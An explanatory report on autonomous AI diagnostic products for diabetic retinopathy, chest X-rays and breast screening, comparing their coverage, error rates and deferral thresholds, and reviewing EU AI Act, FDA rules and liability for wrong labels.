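Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the examination to primary care. Staff photograph each eye twice, and the program gives one of three results. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared these results with an expert reading centre's findings, which were based on wider photographs and a second type of retinal scan. The actions in the table come from a later filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), summarised by the consultancy Innolitics.

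| Result | What the clinic does | Patients | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refers the patient to an eye specialist | 238 | 65 (27%) |
| Not detected | Tests again in 12 months | 581 | 25 (4.3%) |
| Insufficient image quality | Has no label to act on | 33 | |

The program labelled 819 of the 852 patients who had a reference diagnosis, a coverage of 96.1%. It mislabelled 11% of those 819 patients, but most of the errors were false positives, each of which uses up an appointment. The 25 false negatives matter more because those patients would wait a year for their next test. The program found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

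The trial took place in ten US primary care clinics in 2017. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and had four hours of training. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

IDx-DR defers only when the photographs are still poor after repeated attempts. The operator has three attempts, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and has three more. About 24% of patients needed the drops. A patient with sharp photographs always gets a label, however close the score is to the threshold.

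Of the 33 patients without usable photographs, 10 had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the others (30% against 24%). The benefit of deferring on these patients depends on what the clinic does next. If it sends all 33 to a specialist, 88% of all patients with the disease reach one, compared with 83% if nobody follows them up.

The company fixed the threshold before the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues report the accuracy targets they had discussed with the FDA, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but no figure for the harm of a missed case. The measured sensitivity was 87.2% (confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), so the true value could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, which is a good reason to test a threshold on local patients.

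The reading centre also noted drusen (deposits that are an early sign of AMD) or related damage in 26 patients, findings outside the program's scope. The program reported "not detected" for 13 of them and referred the other 13 for retinopathy, which they may not have had. "Not detected" may be correct for retinopathy, but a patient could easily take it to mean that their eyes are healthy.

### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

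Oxipit's ChestLink either reports a chest X-ray as normal or leaves it to a radiologist. It never reports a disease on its own, so the only error it can make without a radiologist is to report an abnormal X-ray as normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first product with European approval for this use.

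In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on old X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference labels. The program released 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones.

The program held back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and this result is usually summarized as a sensitivity of 99.1%. It released only 130 X-rays in total, a coverage of 8.5%. Those 130 included the other 10 abnormal X-rays, so its accepted-case error rate was 7.7%.

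Most of the ten errors were not urgent, and only one was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia. Plesner nevertheless said in a press statement that the team could not find a single X-ray on which the program had made a major mistake. Deferral would not have prevented all ten errors. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the hospitals' own reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. That figure may understate what the radiologists noticed, because they sometimes leave out old or trivial findings on purpose.

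A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), looked for "unremarkable" X-rays, which may have minor findings that need no action. It covered 1,961 patients, 730 of whom had unremarkable X-rays, and tested three thresholds, each corresponding to a chosen share of missed disease.

| Remarkable X-rays missed | Unremarkable X-rays released | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate |
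|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 1) | 179 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 1% (about 12) | 344 | 18% | 3% |
| 2% (about 25) | 385 | 21% | 6% |

The program's mistakes were also worse than the radiologists'. When the team set the program to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of remarkable X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, Plesner suggests that this is because radiologists know why the patient had the X-ray, while the program lacks that information. The earlier calculation for referrals holds only if a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever makes it. Here the program's mistakes do more harm, so its error rate must be lower than the radiologist's for its label to be the better choice.

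Results are better where fewer patients are ill. *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* used 14,057 outpatient X-rays, 71% of which showed nothing that required action. The program would have released about 21% of them. Roughly 1.4% of those releases would have been wrong, but the program missed no critical findings.

These were all estimates of what automatic reporting would do. Plesner wants hospitals to try one of the thresholds in a prospective study before they adopt the method widely.

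### Decision referral in German breast screening

The German studies began with a program that was less accurate than the doctors. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a scheme they called decision referral. As in CoDoC, the program labels the mammograms with very low or very high scores, and a radiologist decides the rest. The team used separate mammograms to set the thresholds so that the program would reach a chosen accuracy on the cases it decides.

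| Test at outside sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The program decided 63% of the cases in the last row.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, the study of this approach in practice, which covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites from 2021 to 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual, and the program could no longer decide any case. It tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

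Screening found cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, while recalls for further tests were slightly lower with the program (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). The safety net contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses. So the clearest benefit came from the program's confident positives, although its tags on normal mammograms could save the most work.

The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the program. The team corrected statistically for differences between the two groups of women, but couldn't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

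PRAIM also gives a rough error rate for the "normal" tag. Among the women screened with the program, radiologists found 20 cancers on mammograms it had tagged as normal, or about one for every 7,400 tags. If the program had cleared those mammograms without a radiologist, screening would have missed those 20 cancers. The true number of missed cancers is probably higher, because the tag may have made radiologists less watchful and the published results leave out interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

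### MASAI and the second reader

MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, counted interval cancers. Its program gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The program's score therefore determined whether a mammogram got a second reader.

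| | Two readers | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, so about one mammogram in eight still had two readers. The first analysis, of 80,033 women, had been less conclusive. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the rise in detection in that analysis, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

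The interval cancer rate is the most important result for safety because it shows whether screening missed more cancers with one fewer reader. The rate was 12% lower with the program, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore supports the claim that the new scheme is not much worse than double reading, but it does not prove that the scheme prevents interval cancers.

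With the program, screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit real because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm, and only later screening rounds can show how many.

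The results are also hard to credit to the threshold alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the program gave radiologists decision support as well as sorting the mammograms. A single reader may do better with that support than without it, so a clinic that copied only the threshold might not get the same results.

The meaning of a score of 10 can change between software versions. In Norwegian data, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of the women with those cancers would have had a single reader under either version.

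### The price of a missed disease

Chow's rule gives a way to compare these products. If clinician review always found the disease, accepting a group of the model's labels without review would do less harm than reviewing them all only if one missed case did less harm than all the reviews avoided per missed case.

| Accepted label | Accepted | Missed | Reviews saved per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, "not detected" | 581 | 25 with retinopathy | 23 |
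| ChestLink, "normal" | 130 | 10 abnormal | 13 |
| ChestLink, critical findings only | 130 | 1 critical | 130 |
| Outpatient X-rays | about 2,940 | about 42 | 70 |
| PRAIM tags, if released | about 148,000 | at least 20 cancers | at most 7,400 |

The cancer program has by far the highest figure, as it should. The others are harder to rank because both the diseases and the reviews differ. A radiologist might read 130 chest X-rays in a few hours, while 23 appointments with an eye specialist take up several days of patients' time.

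By this arithmetic, a clinic that considers a missed case of retinopathy worse than 23 appointments should refer everyone. This assumes that patients attend, and many people with diabetes would not. If the realistic alternative to IDx-DR is no examination, the program prevents misses and the limit of 23 does not apply. Specialists also miss the disease, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found only 33% to 73% of cases.

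In MASAI, the program saved about 880 readings per 1,000 women, with no extra interval cancers on the best estimate. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, there would be about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,800 readings saved.

These averages can make a loose threshold look safer than it is. In the second Danish study, moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one releases 176 more X-rays and misses about 11 more that matter, which saves 16 readings per additional miss. Moving to the loosest threshold releases only 54 more and misses about 13 more that matter, which saves roughly 4 readings per additional miss, although the overall average is still 16. A hospital that chose the loosest threshold would be accepting each of those last misses to save about four readings, and probably few radiologists would agree to that.

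The Danish team fixed three sensitivities and reported the results. IDx-DR had to meet minimum values for sensitivity and specificity. Neither approach bases the threshold on the harm of a missed case, so a clinic that wants to know whether the threshold suits its patients has to calculate that itself.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body must certify it. The main obligations for these devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Until 2028,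 the existing EU regulation on medical devices governs these products, and it already requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose.

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the duties that matter most for deferral:

- **Declared limits (Article 13):** the instructions must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and the known circumstances that could affect it.
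- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or ignore an output.
- **Accuracy (Article 15):** the system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the instructions must declare.

None of these articles sets a minimum confidence or requires a system to withhold a doubtful label. A program that labels every patient could in principle comply if its instructions describe where it fails and a clinician can overrule it. Human oversight also does not require a doctor to check each result. The Act requires two people to confirm an output only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For other systems, oversight must match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy.

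If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A new confidence threshold could well count as a significant change, since it changes which patients get a label without a doctor.

The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. A separate December 2025 proposal would amend the device regulations and the list that connects them to the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects this to make the device rules the primary framework. Manufacturers might then face the duties on limits and oversight through device law instead.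 Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

Britain has a much stricter rule for X-rays. Nash and colleagues explain that its regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. In effect, the law sets coverage at zero for every program, regardless of accuracy. Nash and colleagues want regulators to work out what evidence would justify an exception.

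### What the FDA requires

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that a later version kept these limits and could be used with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. A clinic can verify most of these conditions with simple checks before running the program.

The decision also created a class of "retinal diagnostic software devices" with its own regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, which originated in the FDA document that Innolitics reproduces. The label must describe the patients and clinics in the manufacturer's study and report performance for each output, with confidence intervals. It must also warn users not to screen for diseases outside the approved use. This warning is the FDA's response to the problem of patients with drusen whose result was "not detected", but it helps only if somebody reads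 it and passes it on to the patient.

The regulation sets no confidence level and does not require an output such as "insufficient quality". The FDA judged the accuracy of IDx-DR as a whole, including its quality check.

A manufacturer that wants to change an authorised model normally needs a new FDA review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated reviews with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the plan should list the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will test each one, and assess the risks. A plan could presumably cover a new threshold if it described how the manufacturer would choose and validate it.

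This leaves clinics with less freedom than the calculations for the AMD program assumed. A clinic can't change the threshold of a locked product such as IDx-DR to suit its own patients. It can test the product locally and decline to use it for groups in which the product performs badly. It can also add referrals, for example sending every patient without usable photographs to a specialist.

### Who answers for a wrong label

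If a patient with retinopathy gets the result "not detected" from IDx-DR and loses some sight before the next test, the manufacturer may be liable, because it accepts liability in its contracts. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It gives the company a direct financial reason to set the threshold carefully, although its losses from a lawsuit may not match the patient's harm.

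For most other products, it is unclear who is responsible for a decision. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for radiology software usually make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision. This works when a radiologist looks at the image, but they find it hard to apply to an autonomous report that no professional has seen. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that installed the program. Nash and colleagues expect court cases to settle part of the question.

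The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make the law somewhat clearer. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. But a wrong label doesn't by itself prove a defect. If a manufacturer declares that 4% of its product's negative results are wrong, and a patient receives one of those wrong results, the product may have worked as described. The patient would probably need to show that the error rate was higher than declared, that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or that the clinic used it on someone outside its approved scope. In the last case, the claim may be against the clinic.
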